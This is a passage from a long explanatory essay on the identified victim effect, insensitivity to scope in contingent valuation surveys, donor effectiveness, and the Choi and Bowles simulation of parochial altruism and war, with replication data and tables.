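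Small and colleagues concluded that people give to Rokia out of sympathy and that deliberate thought weakens its influence. In their view, statistics arouse little sympathy, so there is little for thought to weaken. Their measurements support this account only modestly. In the first experiment, they asked participants how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and the answers did not differ significantly between the two appeals. Feelings did predict donations more closely among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other conditions), but with about 30 people in each condition, chance could easily produce that difference.

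Besides the description and number of the victims, the appeals also differed in how much good a few dollars seemed likely to do. Rokia's text promised that a gift would change her life for the better, and mentioned food, education and medical care. Readers of the statistics learned only that their money would go towards relieving a food crisis in several countries.

Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so the only clear error is inconsistency, which people can remove by giving less to the one victim or more to the many. They also suggest that charities may be right to use a poster child, because donors might give less in total without her, even though concentrating money on her would be inefficient. A 2025 study, *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, found a similar asymmetry using a different method that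 included having people read the testimonies of Syrian refugees.

### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied identification and number separately. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem to imagine either one sick child or eight, who would die unless someone raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The total cost was the same for one child as for eight. Some students learned nothing more, while others learned the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a photograph. These are the average amounts, in shekels, that they said they would give:

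| Information | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Identification raised the offers for one child but made no difference for eight. When full details were given, people offered almost twice as much for the single child as for the group that included her. The results were noisy, though. The interaction between identification and number only just reached significance, and the lowest figure in the table is for a single child described only by age, which no theory predicts.

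In a later experiment, Kogut and Ritov paid 78 students ten shekels each and invited them to make real donations. Students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children. That experiment had no unidentified children, but a companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), reported experiments that used real donations and varied whether victims were identified. According to Small and colleagues, the single child's advantage disappeared when people could give to the child, the group or both, and the average donation was lower than when people saw only one of the two appeals.

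### Why one victim might count for more

One explanation is that people respond to the proportion of a group that is affected. Ten deaths seem a calamity in a village of 200 but barely register in a country of many millions. A single identified victim is in effect a group of one, so saving her saves the whole group, while a few dollars for a famine seem to help only a tiny fraction of the victims. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes of the effect in 1997 and found strong support only for this one. It cannot account for the Israeli results, however, because Kogut and Ritov told participants that the treatment would go to all eight children or to none, so the proportion saved was the same for one child as for eight.

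Vividness may also explain the effect. In the Israeli data, people offered significantly more for a single identified child than for an unidentified one only when they saw the version with a photograph. Kogut and Ritov argue that people readily form a coherent impression of one person but not of a group, which would explain why people offered no more for eight photographed children than for eight anonymous ones. Jenni and Loewenstein had found little sign that vividness mattered, perhaps because their participants considered several victims in succession and so treated them as a group.

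Vivid victims might also be more upsetting. In their second experiment, Kogut and Ritov asked 112 students to rate how worried, upset and sad they felt on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.3 for a single identified child, 4.0 for a single unidentified child and 4.4 for a group, whether identified or not. More distressed participants offered more money, and controlling for distress weakened the interaction between identification and number. Ratings of sympathy and compassion hardly differed between conditions. If emotion is the cause, donors may be trying partly to relieve their own discomfort. But participants rated their distress after saying how much they would give, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match.

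### Pooling the studies

In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons, Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.10. The effect was about 0.20 for a single identified victim, and identifying a group did not increase helping. By comparison, the gap between Rokia and the famine statistics had a d of nearly 0.9.

Much of this difference arises because the early experiments were small. With 30 people in each condition, a gap has to exceed a d of about 0.5 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.10 or 0.20, any significant result from an experiment of that size exaggerates the effect at least twofold. Detecting a d of 0.10 reliably would take about 1,600 people in each condition.

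Lee and Feeley saw little sign of publication bias. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that averages the estimates of many statistical models, giving more weight to those that predict the data better. Some of the models assume a real effect, and some assume that journals favour positive results. The reanalysis found moderate evidence of publication bias. The data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, and the average correlation fell to 0.002. In a signed peer review of another team's work, Feldman adds that the three largest studies had found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

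Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method pulls estimates towards zero twice, first through its assumptions about how large a real effect would be, and again by averaging in models that assume no effect. An estimate near zero therefore does not prove that the true average is zero.

Lee and Feeley's choice of studies also matters. They included cases where believers in the effect would not expect to find it, such as groups of victims, people responsible for their own misfortune, and appeals for Rokia made after the lesson. They left out Small and Loewenstein's 2003 experiments. The reanalysis is strong evidence against a general tendency to favour identified victims, but weaker evidence against an effect limited to single children in photographs.

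### Two failed replications

New experiments avoid many of these problems, because their results do not depend on which studies reached a journal. Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison between Rokia and the famine statistics with hypothetical donations and found no difference. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, reports that identification explained essentially none of the variation in giving, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3%, or a d of about 0.11. Because participants did not favour Rokia, the experiment could not confirm that teaching people about the effect removes it.

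*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second Israeli experiment. The researchers recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after preregistered exclusions. Participants read about either one sick child or eight who needed a drug that cost $500,000, imagined they had just earned $5, and said how much of it they would give. The researchers used the original photographs, slightly distorted, with American names. They also added versions that explicitly described the children as American or Russian.

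Majumder and colleagues found that neither identifying the children nor varying their number had the predicted effect on donations, and identification did not matter more for one child than for eight. Participants did offer less to identified Russian children than to identified American ones (d = 0.24). Kogut and Ritov reported in 2007 that a single identified victim attracts extra help only when in the donor's in-group, but Majumder and colleagues did not find this pattern.

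### How far the defence holds

Defenders of the effect can object that hypothetical donations lack the emotional pull of real ones. This objection has some merit for the replication of the Rokia experiment, because the original participants held real dollar bills. Studies with actual donations also had a slightly higher average correlation in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis (0.08), although that figure is not corrected for publication bias. But the objection cannot explain why Majumder and colleagues failed to replicate the Israeli experiment, because that experiment also used hypothetical donations.

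Real money has not reliably produced the effect elsewhere. In *Victim's identification and social categorization*, Regasa, Galmarini and Porro (2024) gave 208 Italian students €10 each and invited them to share it with a charity for adolescents with learning difficulties. The researchers carried out the decisions of one student in four. Students gave less on average when the appeal identified the adolescent. The experiment was small and not preregistered, so it does not show that identification reduces giving, but it does not support the defence either.

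A better objection is that Majumder and colleagues let people offer only whole dollars up to $5, whereas the Israeli students could name any sum. The average offer was about $3, and more than a third of participants offered the full $5 when the children were identified as American. A limit that so many people reach can hide differences between conditions. But the limit did not apply to distress, which both teams measured on the same seven-point scale. In the original experiment, the difference in distress between a single identified child and a single unidentified one was large (d of about 0.9). The American replication found no such difference, although it had roughly 230 people in each condition.

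Online workers may also respond less to an appeal than students whom a researcher approaches in person. But other biases do appear in online samples. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, tested 1,403 people through the same online platform and found that they preferred to help their in-group (d = 0.52) and favoured charities that seemed to waste less (d = 0.70). These preferences may depend less on emotion than a reaction to a child's photograph does. Still, participants in Majumder and colleagues' replication reported less distress and offered less money when the identified children were Russian, so they had evidently read the descriptions and responded to them.

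Identification may also have opposite effects in different circumstances. A name can reveal that a victim belongs to an out-group, and a story can make the victim seem to blame. Regasa and colleagues cite studies in which identification reduced donations to lower-caste people in India, and in which Greek donors gave less to a Roma child than to a child of no stated ethnicity. Donors may differ too. According to *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly*, a 2025 study, people who care little about loyalty are more generous when they think about a cause abstractly, while people who care a lot about loyalty are less generous. These opposite effects could produce an average near zero. But this explanation gives up the claim that identified victims generally receive more. Also, researchers who can choose among many conditions after seeing their data will often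 find one in which the effect seems to occur.

### Which claims survive

The evidence does not support the general claim that people reliably give more to an identified victim than to unidentified ones. Feldman lists more than a dozen papers from 2016 onwards with null, weak or mixed results. He co-authored both failed replications and acknowledges that some readers may see a conflict of interest, but much of the list comes from other laboratories. It includes three studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 participants in total, in which identifying the victim had no overall effect on any measure.

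It remains possible that one photographed child attracts slightly more help than one anonymous child, with a d of perhaps 0.2 at most. The experiment by Majumder and colleagues had only a little better than an even chance of detecting a difference that small between two of its conditions. A good test would need about 400 people in each condition, real donations and a preregistered plan, and no such test has settled the question. FORRT's database lists one replication of the Rokia experiment and one of the Israeli experiment, both from 2024, and both failed. The main evidence for the claim that merely choosing a victim in advance raises giving is still the two modest experiments from 2003.

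The original result was the main evidence that careful thought makes donors less generous. It is now weak evidence, because the failed replications found no preference for Rokia that donors could correct. Yet researchers still treat the identified victim effect as established. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, which tests whether language models show the effect, calls it "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology and behavioral economics". *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), which studies charts about people in need, also presents the early results without mentioning the failed replications.

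When the children were anonymous, the number to be saved made little difference to what people offered, even though saving eight cost no more than saving one. Students in the first Israeli experiment offered 47 shekels to save one child and 44 to save eight. In the second, the offers were 36 and 45 shekels. Participants in the American replication of the second experiment offered about as much for one child as for eight.

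## Insensitivity to the number helped

Similar offers for one child and for eight reveal little about how people respond to thousands. Economists have tested much larger numbers, mostly in studies of animals and the natural environment, because courts and regulators needed to put a price on damage to nature.

Contingent valuation uses surveys to value a good that nobody sells. Researchers describe a plan to clean up a river, for example, and ask people how much they would pay for it. The answers can include nonuse value, which is what the river is worth to people who will never fish or swim in it. Surveys are close to the only way to estimate nonuse value, because people do not reveal it through what they buy. But if people offer the same amount no matter how much of the river the plan would clean, a court can hardly use their answers to set damages.

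### Birds in oil ponds

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known test of this insensitivity. In May and June 1991, 1,205 adults recruited at two malls near Atlanta filled in a questionnaire that took 10 to 12 minutes. The researchers excluded full-time students because they often rely on their parents' income. They chose Atlanta because it lies outside the Central Flyway, the bird migration route in the questionnaire, so few shoppers would have hunted or watched its birds.

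Participants read that waterfowl on this route died when they landed in ponds of waste oil. A federal rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Participants then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the netting.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions, which differed only in whether the netting would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. Each version also gave this number as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the route ("much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent").

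Desvousges and colleagues excluded 350 answers. Of these, 206 contained no number, and 95 were zeros from people who rejected the question, for instance because they thought the oil companies should pay. The other 49 were extreme offers, nearly all of them very large. The remaining 855 gave these results:

| Birds saved each year | Answers | Average offer | Median offer | Average per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
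| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The first and last averages give the exponent b, which describes how concern scales with number:

b = ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by 10%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Individual offers varied widely, so the estimate of b is imprecise, but its rough 95% confidence interval is only −0.06 to 0.10.

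The question itself may have made the answers less sensitive to the number of birds. When Desvousges and colleagues tested early drafts, many people estimated what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The researchers added a sentence to correct this. Any shoppers who still estimated the cost had no reason to answer differently for more birds, because the same nets would cover the same ponds.

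Exxon paid for the research. Its tanker Exxon Valdez had run aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The company expected the authorities to use contingent valuation in their claim for damages, so it stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, writes in the foreword to the 2010 edition that Exxon did not influence the team's choice of topics. He adds that the team kept the experiments simple because they might have to explain them to a judge or jury. In his preface, William Desvousges recalls that the team was responding to a list of research ideas from Exxon, whose staff commented on all aspects of the work. He writes that the result surprised him because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

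This history is a reason to look closely at choices that could have favoured Exxon, such as a short questionnaire in a busy mall and percentages that made the three programmes sound alike, and to want other evidence before accepting the researchers' conclusion that contingent valuation cannot measure nonuse values accurately. It is no reason to think the figures are false. Economists on the other side had clients too, and Boyle had originally worked for the government's lawyers, until the two sides agreed to swap him for an economist on Exxon's team.

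### Why people might ignore the number

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues argued that people judge such a programme by picturing a single case. A shopper who reads about the ponds imagines one bird struggling in the oil, and that image determines the offer. The image is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. If they are right, b should be close to zero, as it was in Atlanta, but offers should change if the animal is more appealing or its death more painful.

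Kahneman had earlier proposed, with the economist Jack Knetsch, that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the pleasant sense of having contributed to a good cause. A small cause may provide as much of this satisfaction as a large one. Both theories predict that offers will stay about the same however many birds would be saved, so the bird study can't distinguish between them.

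People may instead notice numbers but become less sensitive as the numbers grow, so that the first death shocks them but the thousandth has almost no further effect. In that case b lies between 0 and 1, and each tenfold increase should raise offers by the same proportion. In Atlanta, offers fell by $2 at the first tenfold step and rose by $10 at the second, but both changes could easily have been due to chance.

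Economists regard diminishing value as normal, since a second coat is worth less than the first. Whether it makes sense for saving birds depends on what people care about. Someone who wants the species to survive has little reason to pay much more to save 200,000 birds out of 8.5 million than to save 2,000, but someone who cares about each bird's suffering does have a reason, because the last bird suffers as much as the first.

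People may also judge by proportions instead of totals. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants required about 11 times as many lives saved for the same grant, apparently because saving 9,000 out of 290,000 seemed a poor result.

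Attention to proportions could explain much of the bird result. Desvousges and colleagues included percentages because people in earlier focus groups had often worked them out. Respondents who relied on them would have seen a tiny fraction in every version of the survey.

*Compassion Fade* (2014), by Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that concern can fall as the number of victims rises, perhaps from the second victim onwards. The researchers linked the decline to weaker feelings, measured with questionnaires and physiological recordings, and found that they could reverse it by describing several children as a unit.

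If offers really fell as the number helped rose, b would be negative. In Kogut and Ritov's two Israeli experiments, comparing offers for one anonymous child with offers for eight gives a b of −0.03 in one and 0.11 in the other, and offers did not fall in the much larger American replication either. The evidence that people fail to offer more for larger numbers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they offer less.

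Finally, numbers are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of drowned waterfowl, but anyone can see that it is more than 2,000. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern in donations. People who saw a single charity gave more if its administrative costs were low, regardless of how many lives it saved for the money. This preference disappeared when they saw two charities side by side.

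The economist Richard Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reports that people who value several amounts of the same good almost always offer more for the larger amounts. Critics reply that these people only want to look consistent. Carson counters with a survey in which people valued three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They offered more for the second rise than for the first, but much less for the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. They evidently considered the consequences of each rise rather than just offering more money for more water.

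Charity appeals usually arrive one at a time, so separate judgements are a better guide to everyday giving, while comparisons are better for predicting how people would choose between programmes if they saw all the options.

### Tests that find sensitivity

Carson had led the survey that Alaska commissioned after the oil spill, and he became a leading critic of the view that people are generally insensitive to scope. He argues that the insensitivity comes from particular surveys and that good design can avoid it. His main evidence is a list of more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different versions of the good, so participants could not adjust their answers to look consistent. For example, groups offered significantly more for larger areas of Canadian farmland and for preventing more road deaths. Carson attributes the few findings of insensitivity mainly to small samples,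 poor questionnaires, and surveys by telephone or in shopping malls.

Carson also questions Kahneman's original evidence. In 1984 Kahneman used a graph to argue that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one small district. Carson estimates from the same graph that they would pay about 50% more. He also criticises a companion to the bird study, in which people offered no more for a programme against all oil spills than for one against small spills. The questionnaire had promised to prevent 90% of the damage from small spills but only 75% from large ones.

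Carson's list refutes the claim that people are always insensitive. It is less informative about b, because some of the studies compared different kinds of benefit, such as clearer air alone and clearer air with better health. Those comparisons show that people read the descriptions, but they don't show how people's offers grow with the number helped.

A list of successes also does not show how often such tests succeed. Whitehead (2024) reports in *They doth protest too much, methinks* that Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train counted the studies in 2012 and found that little more than a third clearly passed. The rest failed or had mixed results. Whitehead, whose own work was in the count, objects that it penalised candour, because a study counted as mixed if it reported some analyses that found an effect and others that did not.

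Carson also reanalysed three experiments that Exxon had funded. After he trimmed the extreme offers from the bird study, offers rose by a statistically significant amount, from about $48 for the smallest programme to $64 for the largest. This still implies a b of only about 0.07, and Carson himself counts the study as evidence of insensitivity. David Schkade and John Payne had given the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. Without the two highest offers, the averages in their study were $54, $62 and $88, or a b of 0.11. But removing inconvenient answers after seeing the data is risky, particularly with fewer than 30 people in each group.

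The reanalysis of an experiment by Peter Diamond and colleagues is more convincing. One group offered an average of $29 to protect one wilderness area with about a tenth of the total acreage, while another offered $79 to protect all 57 areas. That implies a b of 0.44 if people were responding to acreage, or 0.25 if to the number of areas.

### Explanations that involve no bias

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, identify 13 explanations for why people offer about the same amount for a larger benefit as for a smaller one. Several of these involve no mistake. They tested many of the explanations with a survey about oil spills in Lofoten, a group of islands in Arctic Norway. The Norwegian Research Council paid for the work, so it doesn't have the conflicts of interest found in the Exxon dispute.

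The survey had 1,400 participants from an online panel. They read that a shipping accident would cause an oil spill within ten years unless the state took new precautions. Each person read about one of four spills, the smallest of which would soil 5 kilometres of coast and the largest 400. They then said whether they would accept a yearly tax, of between 100 and 2,500 kroner, to prevent it. From the share of people who accepted each tax, Lopes and Kipperberg estimated these averages:

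| Size of spill | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| Small | 1,086 kroner |
| Medium | 1,418 kroner |
| Large | 1,639 kroner |
| Very large | 1,869 kroner |

Only the difference between the smallest and largest spills was statistically significant. With spill size measured in kilometres of coast, these two spills give a b of about 0.12. Each doubling of the soiled coast added roughly 120 kroner, and this steady rise fits diminishing sensitivity better than it fits the idea that people picture a single case.

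The most obvious harmless explanation is a limited budget, which keeps b below 1 in such a survey but does not explain a b of 0.02. Even with a b of 0.3, the average offer for 200,000 birds would have been only about $320 a year. Defenders answer that most of a household's income goes to fixed expenses, which leaves little for the environment. If so, richer households should respond more to the size of the damage. Lopes and Kipperberg found no sign of this in Norway, where b was about 0.10 among households with more than 450,000 kroner a year.

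People may also think about their fair share of the cost instead of the value of the result. Someone who gives $25 to any respectable environmental cause will give $25 to save 2,000 birds or 200,000, and may earn the same reputation either way. The median of $25 in all three Atlanta groups fits this habit. The habit can be reasonable, since a household's share of the cost of the nets does not depend on how many birds the nets save.

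Some Norwegian participants reported similar motives. They said they agreed to the tax because it was about what they usually gave to charity, or because they would pay for any good environmental cause. When Lopes and Kipperberg controlled for such answers, b rose to about 0.18, but the statistical tests were no clearer.

A fair-share rule is a defense against the charge that donors are irrational, but it does not show that their concern grows with the number of victims. If everyone gives a fixed amount to each cause, a disaster with a hundred times as many victims raises no more money. This does no harm when the total cost of helping is the same however many victims there are, as with the nets. When the total cost rises with the number of victims, a fair share would have to rise too.

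Answers can also vary less with the number helped when people doubt what a survey tells them. Carson cites a survey in which people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve three quarters of them, probably because they doubted that any plan could save every farm. The Norwegian participants read that the spill was certain without new precautions, but on average they put the probability at 54% for the smallest spill and 27% for the largest. After Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for this, the estimates ran from 1,020 to 2,394 kroner, which raises b from 0.12 to 0.19.

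These estimates depend on how researchers analyse the data. Lopes and Kipperberg had excluded about a quarter of participants because of their stated reasons for accepting or refusing the tax, and the exclusions strengthened the response to spill size. When they used a method that makes fewer assumptions about how willingness to pay varies between people, the averages for the smallest and largest spills were 1,141 and 1,327 kroner, and b was only 0.03.

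### How much sensitivity is enough

After the Exxon Valdez spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked a panel of experts, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether courts could rely on contingent valuation. In 1993 the panel recommended that surveys show adequate responsiveness to scope. Many researchers took this to mean a statistically significant difference, but members of the panel explained a year later that the response should be judged by whether it is large enough to be plausible, not by whether it is significant. With enough participants, even a 1% difference is significant, and with very few, a doubling may not be.

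Economists often measure the response by its elasticity, the percentage change in willingness to pay divided by the percentage change in the amount of the good. The exponent b is one version of this. Lopes and Kipperberg report an elasticity of 0.27 for the same two averages that give a b of 0.12, because they calculate each percentage change relative to the midpoint between the two values. The rise from 1,086 to 1,869 kroner is then 53%, and the rise from 5 to 400 kilometres is 195%. This method cannot produce a change above 200%, so it greatly understates an 80-fold increase and makes people look more responsive.

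The choice of formula can therefore decide whether a survey passes. Lopes and Kipperberg consider an elasticity of 0.2 adequate, and the Norwegian result reaches it by the midpoint method but not by the exponent. Other researchers have suggested thresholds of 0.2 or 0.5, and Whitehead questions even the lower one. Standard economic theory allows any value between 0 and 1, so it does not determine which threshold is right.

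Some critics prefer the adding-up test, which needs no threshold. Suppose people would pay $30 for programme A and, once they had it, another $20 for programme B. They should then pay $50 for both. The test allows for diminishing value, because people put a price on B when they already have A. If they offer about $30 each for A, B and the pair, they are probably giving a standard contribution to whatever the researcher describes.

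Carson objects that the test relies on strong assumptions about what people want. For instance, Diamond's version for the bird study assumes that people are indifferent between saving birds from oil and adding the same number of birds to the population in some other way. The test is also expensive, so researchers have rarely used it.

Another dispute followed BP's Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. With funding from BP, Desvousges, Mathews and Train divided an environmental programme into four parts and concluded in 2015 that the values people gave the parts did not add up to the value they gave the whole. Whitehead, who had consulted for the State of Florida on the same spill, argued that the data were too poor to support this. In places, more people agreed to pay when the price was higher. In one of his models, the parts were worth $1,114 in total, which was within the confidence interval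 for the whole programme ($234 to $2,062).

Whitehead admits that his first critique contained an elementary statistical mistake, but says that correcting it does not change his conclusion. He is right that such a wide interval does not show that the answers failed the test, but they may still have failed it, because $1,114 could be several times what people would pay for the whole.

### When donors know the cost of saving a life

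In surveys about scope, researchers vary the number of people helped and ask participants how much they would give, whereas in studies of effectiveness they vary how many people each dollar helps. Chan and Feldman's online replication included several effectiveness tasks from a 2011 study by Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska. In one, participants imagined dividing money between charity A, which could save a life for $10,000, and charity B, which needed $12,500. Both charities helped people with the same problems and from the same groups.

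To save the most lives, participants should have given everything to A, but they gave B an average of 19%. The loss from this is small, since donors who split $100,000 this way would save about 9.6 lives instead of 10. Careless answers could only raise B's average, because nobody could give it less than 0%.

Baron and Szymanska found that people knowingly chose a less efficient division. In the replication, different participants considered the same pair of charities and said which division was right and which was most efficient. On a scale from 1 (everything to A) to 5 (everything to B), their answers averaged 1.33 for the right division and 1.34 for the most efficient one. Some participants may therefore have misunderstood which division would save more lives, rather than decided that something else mattered more.

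Participants departed furthest from efficiency when choosing between one project with a 75% chance of success and several projects with a 70% chance each. They gave 31% of the money to the projects with the lower chance. This is harder to call a mistake, because spreading the money reduces the risk of helping nobody.

Irrelevant information also influenced participants. When two charities both prevented five deaths for every $1,000, the one that spent less on advertising received about 75% of the money. This preference doesn't change the number of deaths prevented when the charities are equally effective, but a donor who relies on advertising costs could easily choose a worse charity when their effectiveness differs.

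Chan and Feldman's results suggest that people somewhat neglect effectiveness. However, participants made hypothetical choices between two charities side by side, with the cost of saving a life clearly stated. The results do not show how donors respond to a single appeal, or how much more they would give if there were more victims.

### How much insensitivity remains

The surveys with independent groups produce a wide range of values for b:

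| Survey | Increase in size | Change in average offer | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Desvousges and colleagues | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, Schkade and Payne, without the two highest offers | 100 times | $54 to $88 | 0.11 |
| Oil spills, Lopes and Kipperberg | 80 times | 1,086 to 1,869 kroner | 0.12 |
| Oil spills, adjusted for disbelief | 80 times | 1,020 to 2,394 kroner | 0.19 |
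| Wilderness, Diamond and colleagues, by acreage | 10 times | $29 to $79 | 0.44 |

The bird study is at the bottom of this range, so treating it as typical exaggerates the problem. But even the highest value is less than half of what proportional concern would require. Budgets, fair shares and disbelief explain some of the shortfall, but adjusting for disbelief in Norway raised b by only 0.07, and no survey in the table corrects for all three at once.

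These differences in b can change which group matters more. If one stranger counts for 0.3 of a family member, a thousand strangers count for 0.7 of one when b is 0.12, 1.1 when it is 0.19, and about 6 when it is 0.44. The surveys concern birds, coasts and wilderness, where people may care more about a whole population or landscape than about each individual, so b could be higher for human victims. The experiments comparing one child with eight give little evidence of this, but they did not test large numbers.

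## How evolution could have produced narrow concern

Favouring relatives is the easiest part of narrow concern to explain. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half and first cousins an r of one eighth, so help for a cousin has to do four times as much good as help for a brother. People can also gain from helping non-relatives, who may return the favour or tell others about it, and Yamagishi's explanation of in-group favouritism is based on this.

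These theories have more trouble explaining why people risk death for a large group of mostly unrelated people. Charles Darwin thought that tribes with "a greater number of courageous, sympathetic and faithful members" would defeat other tribes and spread (quoted in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles, 2009). But a coward in a brave tribe shares in the victory without facing the danger, so cowards should leave more children than their brave neighbours and eventually take over the tribe. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a computer simulation in which the brave can persist anyway, as long as they are also hostile to outsiders.

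### Twenty groups of 26

The simulated population has 20 groups of 26 adults. These adults are a single generation, so a whole group would have about 78 people, roughly as many as three bands of hunter-gatherers. Everyone inherits two traits, each from one imaginary gene. A person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. This gives four types:

| Type | Pays into a common pool | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights |
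|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Each altruist contributes 0.01 to a shared pool, which could represent shared information or insurance against a bad hunt. The contribution is worth 0.02 to the group, and all 26 members share it equally. If everyone contributes, each person gains 0.01. But a contributor gets back less than 0.001 from their own contribution, so they would always be about 0.009 better off keeping it. People with higher payoffs have more children, so the share of altruists falls within every group.

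When groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group, while parochial people gain nothing.

### When two groups meet

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), also by Choi and Bowles, gives the rules for these meetings. Suppose that hill people meet river people. Half of the hill people are tolerant and 40% are parochial altruists. Among the river people, 40% are tolerant and only 10% are parochial altruists. The probability of a peaceful meeting is the product of the two tolerant shares, so

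probability of hostility = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

A hostile meeting doesn't always lead to war, because evenly matched groups avoid costly fights. The probability of war is the gap between the two shares of parochial altruists:

probability of war, if the meeting is hostile = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

The overall probability of war is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The hill people have about ten fighters and the river people about three. The stronger side wins with probability 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65, and otherwise the war is a draw.

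Each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14. If the river people lose, each of their survivors then dies with probability 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, which leaves about six of the original 26 alive. Children of hill couples move in and replace the dead.

The members of each group then share out the common pool and have children. A child inherits each trait from either parent at random, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist can have children of all four types. There is a small chance of mutation, and a quarter of each group moves to other groups. Choi and Bowles repeated this for 50,000 generations, starting with a population of only tolerant non-altruists.

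### Why the two traits need each other

In this simulation, neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone. Group size is fixed in peacetime, so a generous group cannot outgrow a selfish one, and tolerant altruists contribute to the shared pool without ever winning new territory. Parochial non-altruists give up the gains from peaceful contact, and they don't conquer other groups because they are unwilling to die for their own.

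When the traits occur together, people are hostile enough to start wars and altruistic enough to fight in them. A fighter still does worse than the other members of the group. In the example, each hill fighter has a 3.4% chance of dying in the encounter, a risk that the other hill people do not share. Choi and Bowles found that a parochial altruist could expect to have considerably more children if they were one of the other types, even allowing for the group's greater risk of defeat with one fewer fighter. But most people who die in wars belong to groups with few fighters, and the children who replace them come from groups with many. If this happens often enough, parochial altruists gain more from conquest than they lose in competition with others in their own group.

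The simulated populations spent most of their time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists and 15% were parochial, only 4% were both, and about a quarter of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people were altruists and about 85% were parochial, two thirds were parochial altruists, and three quarters of meetings were hostile.

Each state tends to sustain itself. A parochial person misses many opportunities when most neighbours are tolerant, but few when most are hostile. Among hostile neighbours, a group without fighters is also likely to lose its land. Chance could still push a population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars were most common during these changes, when between 40% and 70% of people were parochial altruists and groups differed most in strength.

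### Migration and massacres

The mechanism works only if groups differ. Migration makes them more alike, and large groups differ less by chance than small ones. When Choi and Bowles raised the migration rate or group size in their simulation, parochial altruists became rarer and fewer people died in war. They based the 25% migration rate on the movements of real hunter-gatherers.

Some of Choi and Bowles's other choices made it harder for parochial altruism to evolve. For example, people chose mates at random within their group, so altruism and parochialism had no built-in tendency to occur together. Parochial altruism also evolved in the simulation without extreme violence. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the figure they took from archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

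How people died is more open to question. Under the formula, everyone on the losing side dies when one side's share of fighters is 40 percentage points higher. But Choi and Bowles describe most conflict between early human groups as intermittent, with occasional casualties. If the same number of people died in small raids, with losses on both sides, groups with many fighters would gain less, because their advantage depends on how many more people the other side loses.

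### How costly altruism could be

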